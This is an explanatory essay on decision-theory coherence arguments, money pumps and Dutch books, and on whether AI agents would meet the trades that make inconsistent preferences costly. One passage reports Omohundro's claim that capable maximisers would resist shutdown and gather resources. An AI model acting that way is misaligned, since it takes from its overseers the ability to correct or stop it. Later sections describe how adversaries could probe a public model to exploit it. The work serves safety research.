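# Whether AI agents face enough trading opportunities to make inconsistent preferences costly

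## The claim that inconsistent agents lose resources, and the premise about offers

Coherence arguments in decision theory link inconsistent preferences to losses. In the simplest one, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap, so after three swaps it holds what it began with and has less money. Since 2007, writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that capable systems should be consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources and capable systems don't waste resources. This prediction assumes, often without its proponents saying so, that someone or something will offer the agent the trades that would make it lose resources.

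### Preferences, expected utility and sure losses

An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X when it could have either, and would give up at least some small amount to get X instead of Y. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. They are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is different from having no view. An agent that is indifferent between two job offers will take whichever one comes with an extra dollar, while an agent with no view about which is better may still have none when one offer includes the extra dollar.

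Expected utility extends utility to uncertain outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it, and a gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with fruit in Arbital's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In his example, an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and someone offers to swap an apple for a coin flip that gives one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has expected utility 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts the swap.

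Preferences are coherent, or consistent, if they can be described as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. The agent's choices must fit such a function, but the agent need not represent it internally. Preferences are guaranteed to fit one if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and two conditions on gambles, called independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third possibility into two gambles never changes which one the agent prefers. Continuity rules out, for example, an outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for a modest gain.

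An agent suffers a sure loss when it ends, in every possible outcome, with less of some valued resource than another available course would have left it, and has nothing to show for the difference. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it began with minus some resource. A Dutch book does the same with bets. Take somebody who puts the probability of heads at 60% and of tails at 70%. By those numbers a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 on tails is worth $0.70. The two together cost $1.30 and pay back $1 however the coin lands. (Economists also use "Dutch book" as a name for money pumps.)

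### The circular taxi ride

Yudkowsky's best-known example is in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 each time for a taxi to the preferred city.

The traveller starts in Berkeley with $150. It prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, so it pays $50 to go there. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it pays another $50. It prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it spends its last $50 to return. It is now back where it started with no money, and because its preferences haven't changed, it would make the same trips again if it had more. Each trip made sense given its preferences, but if it had stayed in Berkeley, it would still have the $150.

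This argument assumes that the traveller consistently wants money, or something money can buy, an assumption Yudkowsky states. Without it, one could equally describe the traveller as wanting Berkeley at breakfast, San Francisco at noon, San Jose in the afternoon and Berkeley again at night, and as thinking $150 a fair price for the tour, in which case there is no loss. Any behaviour can be described as consistent in this way, because the agent always maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the history it brings about and 0 to every other history. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to Yudkowsky's argument, and Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), concluded that Shah was broadly right. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson addresses the same problem in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such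 arguments. If outcomes can be distinguished as finely as one likes, no sequence of choices counts as inconsistent, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only where it could be rational to care about the difference.

The claim that inconsistent agents lose resources is meaningful only if we specify a resource and assume that the agent wants more of it. This assumption seems reasonable for most AI systems that anyone would build. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, expects systems with anything like preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Making the preferences of a system that cares about clicks more consistent would probably make it better at getting clicks, and it would be odd if the system instead came to want one exact sequence of events. Under this assumption, we can check whether an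 agent has lost anything by looking at a record of its resources.

### The argument and where it came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the argument into AI in a series of talks in 2007 and 2008. Economists already had theorems that derived expected utility from axioms, or conditions that a rational agent is supposed to accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro pointed out that an AI which evolved in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey anyone's axioms. He thought it would be a much stronger argument to show that violating them leaves the agent worse off. He therefore recast the theorems in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or free energy) with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. In his example, an agent drives in circles between Palo Alto, San Francisco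 and Berkeley. Yudkowsky's taxi ride is a variant of this example.

A few weeks later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro put the general claim flatly: an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for nothing. He also drew consequences that explain why AI safety researchers took an interest. Maximisers of almost any utility function, even a chess program, would have reason to resist shutdown and to gather resources. Yudkowsky later put the weight on optimisation, meaning whatever process makes a system better at what it does, whether that is training, selection or self-modification. Optimisation that is strong and general enough should remove any behaviour that is plainly worse than a cheaply computable alternative, and paying to go in a circle is plainly worse than staying at home. He attached several caveats,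 but the core of the argument has three steps:

1. For any agent with inconsistent preferences, there is a series of trades or bets, each acceptable to the agent, that ends in a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not take sure losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Philosophers dispute parts of the first step. Even Gustafsson, who thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first step is entirely right.

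### Possible offers and actual offers

The problem is that the first step concerns what could happen to an agent, while the second concerns what will happen. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent who breaks some requirement would, "in some possible situation", pay for something it could have kept for free. One such situation is enough, however far-fetched. That suits Gustafsson's purpose of finding out what rationality requires, because defective preferences are defective whether or not anyone ever exploits them. It works less well for a prediction, because a developer has a reason to fix an AI that keeps losing money but may never notice anything wrong with one that would lose money only in a situation that never comes up.

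Suppose the only taxi in the region runs from Berkeley to San Francisco. The traveller pays $50 once, arrives in a city it prefers, and stays there. Its preferences are still circular, but its offer set has changed. An agent's offer set is the trades and bets it actually encounters, with their order and frequency. If we know only that capable agents do not suffer sure losses, we can conclude only that they lack the inconsistencies that their own offer sets would turn into losses. To conclude that they are fully consistent, we need an extra premise: either the offers are numerous and varied enough to turn every inconsistency into a loss, or the agent repairs inconsistencies that no offer has yet exploited. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper on AI drives, makes a related point: the theorem shows that the agent will lose assets in certain circumstances, which does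 not directly imply that anything will drive the AI to become a maximiser.

Omohundro was aware of the gap. In the Singularity Summit talk, he described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring, but they hadn't, so the weakness survived. Omohundro said that evolution pushes towards rationality only in situations that actually occur. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, extends this to economics, where competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting.

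Omohundro answered that self-improving AI would be different. Such a system would examine its own structure and look for every possible vulnerability, including those that no competitor had found. This is the second version of the extra premise, and it doesn't require the environment to expose the vulnerabilities. But Omohundro added that the system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. A system that weighs the resources a repair would take against its benefit has to consider how likely it is to face a situation where the irrationality causes a loss. If such situations almost never arise, the repair can wait. So the set of offers matters even for an agent that fixes itself, because it determines which repairs are worth making.

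### When the pressure binds

Coherence pressure is whatever tends to remove inconsistency because inconsistency costs resources, reward or survival. Katja Grace uses the term in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), and adds that for all we know the pressure is so weak as to be often irrelevant. It binds when the losses that actually occur are large enough to change the agent, its training or its survival. For that, four things have to be true:

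1. The offers arrive.
2. The agent accepts them.
3. The loss is large enough to matter.
4. Something responds to the loss by changing the agent.

An agent may receive offers that exploit its inconsistency by chance or because someone chose them for that purpose. Yudkowsky's taxi drivers don't need to know the traveller's preferences, because their routes happen to lead back to the starting point. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean chooses the offers deliberately. A candidate for a university post has been offered a full professorship at $5,000, but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the original offer to the associate post. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate has the first contract again and has lost $60. The dean is an exploiting counterparty,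 meaning a trading partner who picks offers to profit from the agent's inconsistency. He is very well placed to do so because he knows the candidate's preferences and can offer all three contracts.

An agent may also decline a trade. Suppose the traveller knows the taxi routes in advance and can predict its own choices. It reasons that if it went on to San Jose, it would certainly pay for the ride to Berkeley and end up there $150 poorer. It prefers San Francisco to that, so it pays $50 for the first taxi and stays there. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump in this way, but he constructs others that exploit agents who look ahead. These need different offers in a different order, and they require the agent to know the whole set-up beforehand, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do needn't show that your preferences are at fault. An agent that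 treats each trade as if it were the last doesn't have the protection of foresight, so the standard pump can still exploit it.

The existence of a money pump does not determine how much an agent would lose. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut in half, and no utility function over these prizes fits both choices. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay shows how to pump someone with these preferences. In its example, a coin flip decides whether they play, and a switch, initially set to the $1 million prize, decides what they play for. Before the flip they face the second pair, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the flip lets them play, they face the first pair and pay another penny to move the switch back. They are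 certain to lose one or two cents, in a game with a million dollars at stake. Probably nobody would redesign an agent over a loss that small. But an agent that made the same kind of mistake on a million small trades a day would lose at least $10,000 daily, and somebody would look into it.

Yudkowsky mentions several ways an inconsistency might be corrected. The agent may notice that it is wasting money and modify itself, its programmers may notice, or a training process or natural selection may favour variants that don't trade in circles, without anyone noticing. None of these is automatic. Grace lists four things that have to go right for an agent to correct itself. It must detect the inconsistency, which can be hard when the fault lies in how a great many preferences fit together. There must be a realistic chance of a loss big enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must be able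 to alter its own preferences. And it must take the loss as a reason to do so, when it might equally infer that losing the money was good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good. Omohundro's bird attacked its bumper every day for a month and lost hours to it, but did not change.

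## How many offers, and which ones, make an inconsistent agent lose

Whether an inconsistent agent loses anything depends on which offers it receives. For simple kinds of inconsistency, we can work out exactly which offers it must receive to lose.

### Trades in a circle

Suppose the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay $1 for any swap it likes. If it starts with A, it needs three offers to get back to A: C for A, then B for C, then A for B.

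If nobody ever offers A in exchange for B, the agent pays $1 to swap A for C, pays $1 to swap C for B, and then keeps B however long the trading goes on. It has spent $2 to end up with something it likes less than the A it started with, but it can lose this way only once. If two of the three swaps are missing, the agent makes at most one trade, and that trade gets it something it prefers.

The order matters too. Three offers can arrive in six different orders, and only one of those brings an agent that starts with A back to A. In the reverse order, the agent makes a single trade, from A to C, because the offers to swap away B and C came before it had either. If the reversed sequence keeps repeating, the agent gets back to A on the seventh offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the pump to circles of any length, but longer circles are less likely to be completed by chance. A circle of ten goods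 takes ten swaps, and if each is offered once, only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders completes the circle.

A single choice cannot show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent. If the agent gives up A for C, many utility functions fit that choice, and some still fit after it gives up C for B. No utility function over the three goods fits once it also gives up B for A. An agent that faces only one of these choices will neither lose money nor reveal that anything is wrong.

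### Offers that arrive at random

The following model, which is an original illustration and not a published result, estimates how often chance alone would send an agent round the circle. Yudkowsky's traveller is in one of three cities that it ranks in a circle, and it pays $50 for each ride to a city it prefers. It also prefers each of *m* other cities to these three, and ranks those *m* cities consistently. Taxis arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be going to any of the cities.

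The traveller ignores any taxi going somewhere it likes less. That leaves one acceptable destination inside the circle and *m* outside it, so the next ride it takes stays inside the circle with probability p = 1/(m+1). Once it leaves, it never comes back. A complete circuit takes three rides in a row inside the circle, which has probability p³. Two circuits have probability p⁶, three have probability p⁹, and so on. The expected number of complete circuits is the sum p³ + p⁶ + p⁹ + …, which equals p³/(1 − p³).

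| Better cities (*m*) | Chance that the next ride stays in the circle | Expected complete circuits | Expected cost of those circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | everything the traveller has |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/7 | $21.43 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/26 | $5.77 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1,330 | 11 cents |

A single better city cuts the expected loss from everything to about $21. Worse cities only make the traveller wait longer between rides. The loss therefore depends mostly on whether the agent ranks anything above the circle. Random offers will eventually ruin an agent whose favourite things form a circle, but an agent with a circle in the middle of its ranking will probably leave it before going round once.

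A counterparty who wants to exploit the traveller can remove this protection by never mentioning the better cities. If a taxi company runs only the three routes in the circle, the traveller is back in the top row of the table, whatever *m* is, and the company can collect fares until the money runs out. With ten better cities, this can raise the traveller's loss from 11 cents to their whole fortune.

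The model's assumption that the traveller can leave the circle for good favours the traveller. If something put it back in the circle every morning, and enough taxis came each day for it to get out again, then with ten better cities it would complete a circuit about once every 1,330 days, or three and a half years. It might never notice the loss, but a million such travellers would complete about 750 circuits a day and lose more than $110,000. The assumption that offers are uniformly random is also strong, since the taxi routes may happen to run round the circle.

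### Bets

Dutch books have the same structure, and there is a formula for how much they can take. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use it to score the forecasts of 15 language models. Arbitrage profit is the most that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked by betting against a set of stated probabilities:

arbitrage profit = max over *b*, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of min over *j* of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

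- pᵢ is the probability that the agent states for event *i*. It is also the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
- bᵢ is the bettor's stake on event *i*, meaning how many of those tickets the bettor buys. A negative number means selling them.
- *j* runs over the possible outcomes, divided just finely enough to settle every event.
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't, so Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ is the profit on one ticket.
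- Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 caps the total stake, counting sales as well as purchases. Without a cap, the bettor could multiply any guaranteed profit without limit.

For each set of stakes, the bettor finds the worst payoff (the min), then chooses the stakes whose worst payoff is highest (the max). If that payoff is zero, the probabilities are coherent. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this test always gives the right result.

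Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall and 0.3833 for a small rise, which add up to 0.7833. Asked separately for the probability that either would happen, it gave 0.8167. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each outcome for a total of about 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on either happening for about 0.2722, a gain of 0.0111. The bettor keeps this gain whatever the stock does. If it falls or rises a little, the bettor collects a third on one of the tickets bought and pays out a third on the ticket sold. Otherwise, none of the tickets pays.

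If any one of the three bets is unavailable, the other two probabilities are coherent and the guaranteed profit is zero, just as the circle of three goods yields no profit when one swap is missing. Adding an event can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can stake nothing on it and leave the old bets unchanged. Whether it raises the profit depends on how the events are connected. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's comparisons between sets of eight events, the guaranteed profit was higher when a set included every part of some larger event than when its parts were spread among several larger events.

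Arbitrage profit is a rate, so it doesn't measure how much an agent will lose in total. An agent with a hundred unrelated sets of forecasts, each exactly as incoherent as the one about the stock, still has an arbitrage profit of 0.0111, because the bettor has only one unit to spread among them. If the bettor could instead stake up to one unit on every event, a single set would yield 0.0334 and all hundred would yield 3.34. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) recounts a 2015 proof by De Bona and Finger that, with a separate cap on each event, the largest sure loss equals the total distance the probabilities would have to move to become coherent. With a cap on the total stake, it equals the largest move any single probability would have to make when that largest move is kept as small as possible. In the stock example, each of the three probabilities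 moves by 0.0111.

Which bets a gambler should offer an inconsistent agent depends on how the loss is measured. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divide the loss by the money that one side or the other has to put up. Their example in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999) has three events, exactly one of which will happen. An agent will pay $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20 for tickets that each pay $1 if their event happens. A gambler who sells only the $0.60 and $0.70 tickets takes in $1.30 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of $0.30. To cover the possible payouts, the gambler has to put up $0.40 for the first ticket and $0.30 for the second. Selling the $0.20 ticket as well raises the guaranteed profit to $0.50 but requires another $0.80, so the profit falls from about 43% to 33% of the money the gambler puts up.

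| Guaranteed profit divided by | Two expensive tickets | All three tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Money the gambler puts up | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Money the agent puts up | 0.23 | 0.33 |

A gambler who is short of money should therefore ignore the third ticket, even though the agent is willing to buy it. Schervish and colleagues also show that an agent with inconsistent prices can sometimes add a new price without raising the gambler's best rate of profit. If it prices the three tickets at $0.30 each, the gambler can buy all of them for $0.90 and collect $1. The agent can then price a fourth ticket, which pays if either of the first two does, anywhere from $0.60 to $0.70 without changing that rate. For a coherent agent, only one price would fit the prices it has already set.

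Some Dutch books also require bets at different times. Suppose an agent prices a ticket at $0.70 today but expects, on average, to price it at $0.60 tomorrow, after hearing some news. It buys the ticket for $0.70. It also accepts $0.60 today in return for promising to pay, tomorrow, whatever price it then puts on the ticket. Tomorrow it sells the ticket at that price and hands over the proceeds, so it loses $0.10 whatever the news was. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates that the largest share of an agent's starting wealth that such contracts can take for certain is D/(1+D), where D is the largest gap, over all events, between the probability the agent gives now and the one it expects to give after updating. If D is 0.1, that share is about 9%. But a counterparty who trades with the agent on only one of the two days can't take any of its wealth this way.

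### Offers in the middle of a gamble

Timing matters even more for Allais preferences, the pattern in which people take a sure $1 million over a likely $5 million but switch to the $5 million once both prizes are unlikely. Arbital's version of the pump with the switch and the two pennies shows when the offers have to come. Two ten-sided dice, which produce a number from 00 to 99, replace the coin flip. With the switch set to A, the agent wins $1 million on 90 to 99, a 10% chance. With the switch set to B, it wins $5 million on 91 to 99, a 9% chance. The agent pays a penny to move the switch from A to B.

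The counterparty then rolls only the tens die. If it comes up 9, A now gives $1 million for certain and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back. If it comes up anything else, the agent wins nothing and has wasted a penny.

Two offers are enough here, one fewer than for the circle of goods, but the second has to come between the two dice rolls. If it came before either roll, the agent would face the choice it had just made and would leave the switch at B. If it came after both, the agent would be choosing between known sums of money, and its inconsistency would make no difference. Most lotteries don't let players change their tickets partway through, so a person could have Allais preferences all their life and never encounter this pump. The agent also makes the second payment in only one game in ten, so the average loss is 1.1 cents a game.

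Violations of continuity are harder still to exploit. Suppose an agent wants some prize so badly that it will pay a fixed fee for any chance of it, however tiny. A counterparty can repeatedly sell it a one-in-a-billion chance and will almost certainly keep all the fees. But the agent always has some chance of winning the prize, so it never suffers a sure loss.

### Agents that look ahead

The pumps described so far work on agents that consider each offer without looking ahead. Foresight stops the standard pump after a single trade, as it did for the traveller who knew the taxi routes. In this kind of reasoning, called backward induction, the agent works out what it would do at the last choice, then what it should do at the one before, and so on back to the start. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a modified pump in which backward induction leads the agent to lose. *A centipede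 for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) added another.

The neatest example in *Money-Pump Arguments* again involves three offers. The agent has A, and the counterparty first offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B for free, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C, also for free. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and A minus the fee. The agent prefers A even after paying the fee, so it pays to prevent its own later choices, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

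The agent takes only one of the three offers and loses one fee, whereas the simpler agent would keep paying. The counterparty never hands over B or C, but the agent has to believe that it would. Gustafsson shows how to extend the sequence until the agent pays more than $1 million at the outset. But if each extra offer adds a penny, the agent has to foresee about 100 million offers and reason backwards through them.

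Gustafsson has a similar pump for Allais preferences. Consider four lotteries:

- L1 pays $1 million for certain.
- L2 pays $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89%, and otherwise nothing.
- L3 pays $1 million with probability 11%, and otherwise nothing.
- L4 pays $5 million with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer L1 to L2, and L4 to L3. If one of them holds a coin flip that yields L2 on heads and L3 on tails, they will pay to swap L2 for L1 after heads, or L3 for L4 after tails. But a coin flip between L1 and L4 offers the same overall chances as one between L2 and L3 (50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing), so they pay a fee without improving their overall chances. Someone who foresees this will pay the counterparty a smaller fee before the flip to withdraw the later offers.

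An agent with foresight can therefore still be exploited. The simple agent loses money when the right trades happen to come along in the right order, while the agent that looks ahead loses money when it knows exactly which trades are coming and can't prevent itself from accepting them. Agents rarely have such knowledge about chance encounters, so a money pump against an agent that looks ahead more or less requires a counterparty who can announce all the offers in advance and convince the agent that they will arrive.

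An infinite series of offers can make even an agent with consistent preferences lose money. Suppose a counterparty offers more money at every step, forever, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a penalty. Gustafsson replies that backward induction could never lead an agent to accept them all, because an agent that expected to do so would refuse the first. But an agent that considers one offer at a time could still accept them all, since each looks good on its own, and its loss would not come from inconsistent preferences.

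### Agents that remember and keep to plans

An agent can also protect itself by remembering its past trades. Suppose the agent with circular preferences keeps a list of what it has owned and refuses to pay for anything it has already given up. Starting with A, it pays for C, pays for B, and then refuses to pay for A. It makes only two payments, however many offers follow. A stricter rule is never to take anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Under that rule it stops after one trade, because it likes B less than the A it gave up. Both rules depend on the agent's records. If it loses its list after every few trades, or doesn't recognise A when somebody offers it under another name, the counterparty can start collecting payments again.

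The stricter rule also blocks the pump that charges a fee at the start. After refusing to pay the fee, the agent will not accept B, because it likes B less than A minus the fee. After refusing B, it will not accept C, because it likes C less than B. It ends with A and has paid nothing, but at the last offer it keeps A even though it prefers C. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it even when you would now rather do something else.

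Gustafsson rejects six accounts of how resoluteness might work as answers to the money-pump argument. If the agent follows its plan while preferring on balance not to, it is acting against everything it cares about at that moment. If it changes its preferences to suit the plan, that suggests the old ones were flawed. If making the plan removes its ability to do otherwise, the agent has used an option that the original problem didn't include, and the counterparty could make that option expensive. Gustafsson thinks it would also be irrational for the agent to care about keeping to plans or about not being pumped, because that treats a sunk cost as if it still mattered. On this view, once A is gone, the agent has no reason to care that it could have had A for free.

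These replies may be right about what rationality requires, but they don't show that a resolute agent would lose money. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that an agent that picks the best overall strategy at the start, and then enforces it, can depart from expected utility and still never choose a strategy that some alternative beats whatever happens. That protects it from money pumps and from paying to avoid information, another way inconsistent agents can waste resources. *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, without passing up opportunities for gain. Invulnerability implies consistency only under two extra conditions.

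An agent with circular preferences that sticks to a firm plan can end up with as much money as an agent with consistent preferences, so there may be no loss for anyone to notice and correct. For predictions about AI systems or anyone else, this matters more than whether sticking to the plan is rational. An agent that avoids losses by revising its preferences is an exception, because it does become more consistent.

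### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Incomplete preferences are the hardest kind of inconsistency to turn into a loss. Suppose an agent holds job offer A and has no view about whether it is better or worse than job B, and a slightly lower salary for either job wouldn't change that. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for A with $100 off the salary. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with the job it started with for $100 less.

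That takes only two offers, but the agent does not have to accept them. If it decided each time by tossing a coin, it would take the loss a quarter of the time, keep A half the time, and end up with B the remaining quarter. In that last case, the counterparty has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor exploitation scheme and designs one with four offers, each made only if the agent refuses the one before. The agent can pay a small fee to end the dealing and keep A, pay a larger fee for the same thing, swap A for B, or swap A for a slightly worse B. Refusing the small fee could lead to paying the larger one and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A minus the small fee, so a cautious agent pays the small fee at once.

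This scheme works only if the agent might pay the larger fee after refusing the smaller one. The rule against taking anything you like less than something you have turned down prevents that. Unlike with circular preferences, the rule never requires agents with gaps in their preferences to act against a preference, because it only settles choices where they have none. Gustafsson objects that abandoning a plan can't be irrational when the agent doesn't prefer following it to abandoning it. That seems right, but following the plan isn't irrational either, and an agent that follows it keeps its money.

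*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea formally, in defence of the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that let people shut them down. The proposal relies on gaps in the systems' preferences, which critics had argued would lead to losses. Under the formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and chooses one that was not strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. An agent that follows the rule avoids both losses that its preferences would make unavoidable and losses that they would merely permit. The result covers agents that make a fresh plan at every step and agents that use backward induction, including when they are uncertain about what will happen. It requires that the agent's preferences contain no circles with a strict preference in them, so it does not apply to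 the taxi traveller.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers whether such an agent, by keeping track of what it has turned down, would gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences until it behaved as if they were complete. Enough offers would then make it consistent without its losing anything. The paper argues that an agent that knows what choices it may face simply carries out one of the plans it was free to choose at the start, which is not the same as acquiring a new preference. For an agent that doesn't know what choices are coming, the paper proves that it fills in none of its gaps if the later choices involve no new options. If new options do appear, it may fill in some gaps, but others will always remain, no matter how many choices it faces.

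## Arguments over whether AI agents will meet such offers

Theorems about money pumps usually assume that the offers will be made. In a short example, a reader's comment on Elliott Thornley's *there are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes an agent by how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and assumes that no series of moves could return the agent to its starting world with less money. An agent that would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, would therefore demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. The commenter acknowledges that someone might object to the assumption because there is nobody to run the pump.

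This objection matters for predictions about AI but not for theories of rationality. The same is true of the objection that a money pump might cost an agent only pennies. *Money-Pump Arguments* says that being exploited is a sign of irrationality, however small the loss.

### Why the losses might come

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent, because optimisation can remove any visible waste. He accepts that no real agent can be perfectly consistent, because that would take too much computation. In his example, A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. An agent might give A a probability of 30%, then, when asked about A and B together, notice the proof that goes through B and answer 60%. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, and the agent has learned nothing new about the outside world between the two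 answers.

He therefore argues instead that humans should not expect to predict a specific large inconsistency in an advanced agent. If humans can predict one, the reasoning behind their prediction must take little enough computation for the agent to do it too. And if the inconsistency is big enough for humans to care about, it does enough damage to be worth removing.

The claim that reasoning takes little effort is convincing for well-known traps like the taxi ride. It is less clear that humans care only about inconsistencies that harm the agent. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on gaps in an AI's preferences, so safety researchers have good reason to care about those gaps, even though an agent that keeps track of what it has turned down loses nothing by having them.

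The damage an inconsistency does also depends on which other agents are present. In *Agency and Coherence*, a blog post he labels speculative, David Udell imagines a population of things that copy themselves, each with a random set of reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, and get nowhere. Others never go in circles, so they reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies. At first, the inconsistent ones fall into traps only by chance, because inanimate matter produces situations at random. But once the population contains many consistent agents, they seek out the inconsistent ones to take their resources.

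In the taxi model with ten better cities, the traveller lost an average of 11 cents by chance, while an exploiter could take everything. The difference can be even greater for bets. The philosopher Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that if a bookmaker reverses every bet in a Dutch book, the inconsistent agent is certain to win. The language model with inconsistent stock forecasts would have gained 0.0111 per unit staked if the bettor had taken the opposite side of all three bets. If chance decides which side the agent gets, its sure gains and sure losses will roughly cancel out over time, whereas an exploiter always picks the side on which the agent loses. Circular preferences can also lead to sure gains, since a traveller who received enough money for each ride in the reverse direction would come home richer.

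An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources even without bad luck or an adversary. Udell quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. The other traders don't need to know the person's preferences, only to be willing to trade at their usual prices.

Exploiters probably wouldn't find every inconsistent agent, because looking for them costs money. If it costs $1 to test an agent and each inconsistent one yields $100, testing agents at random loses money on average once fewer than one in a hundred is inconsistent. The few inconsistent agents that remain are then fairly safe from exploitation, unless testing gets cheaper.

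### Whether anyone would exploit an AI

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that developers, economic competition and AI itself will all push AI systems to become more capable, and that this will plausibly make them less exploitable, but he doubts it will make them unexploitable. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefit. An AI is likely to lose something only if other agents know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and can do so. For instance, only someone with access to a rare mineral can exploit an AI's circular preferences about it.

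Vineberg's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds several ways an agent with inconsistent probabilities might avoid losses. It might never meet a clever bookmaker, might take steps to avoid them, or might refuse to bet. Even a determined bookmaker might not find the right bets if finding them requires knowing some very complicated logical truth. Vineberg finds a close link between inconsistency and loss only under special conditions. Inconsistent odds can bankrupt an agent if it has to post odds and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses at those odds, and if the opponent wants to win as much as possible and makes no mistakes.

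A trading system that quotes prices all day and deals with anyone who accepts them works under conditions fairly close to these, while a system that writes software and never buys anything does not. A policy of refusing bets would protect many agents with little downside, but an agent whose job is to buy things can't refuse to trade.

A seller can also exploit an AI's inconsistent preferences without knowing them in advance. Grace describes an assistant that takes out a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the one it had for $5. The gym's sales agent can find such customers by offering everyone the same upgrades and discounts and seeing who accepts.

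An AI's preferences may also be easier to discover than a person's. Bales mentions that an adversary could obtain an AI's source code. Even without the code, anyone who can use a public model can ask it about thousands of hypothetical choices, and what they learn will often apply to every other copy. Unlike a con artist who studies one person, someone who studies one model for a month might therefore be able to exploit a million agents.

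It is harder to see who would pump money out of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. People would rarely think of a trick it had overlooked. Another superintelligence might, but if there were only one, its losses would come from chance and its own wasted effort. It might also become very careful in financial markets, where others try to exploit it, but remain inconsistent about things it never trades.

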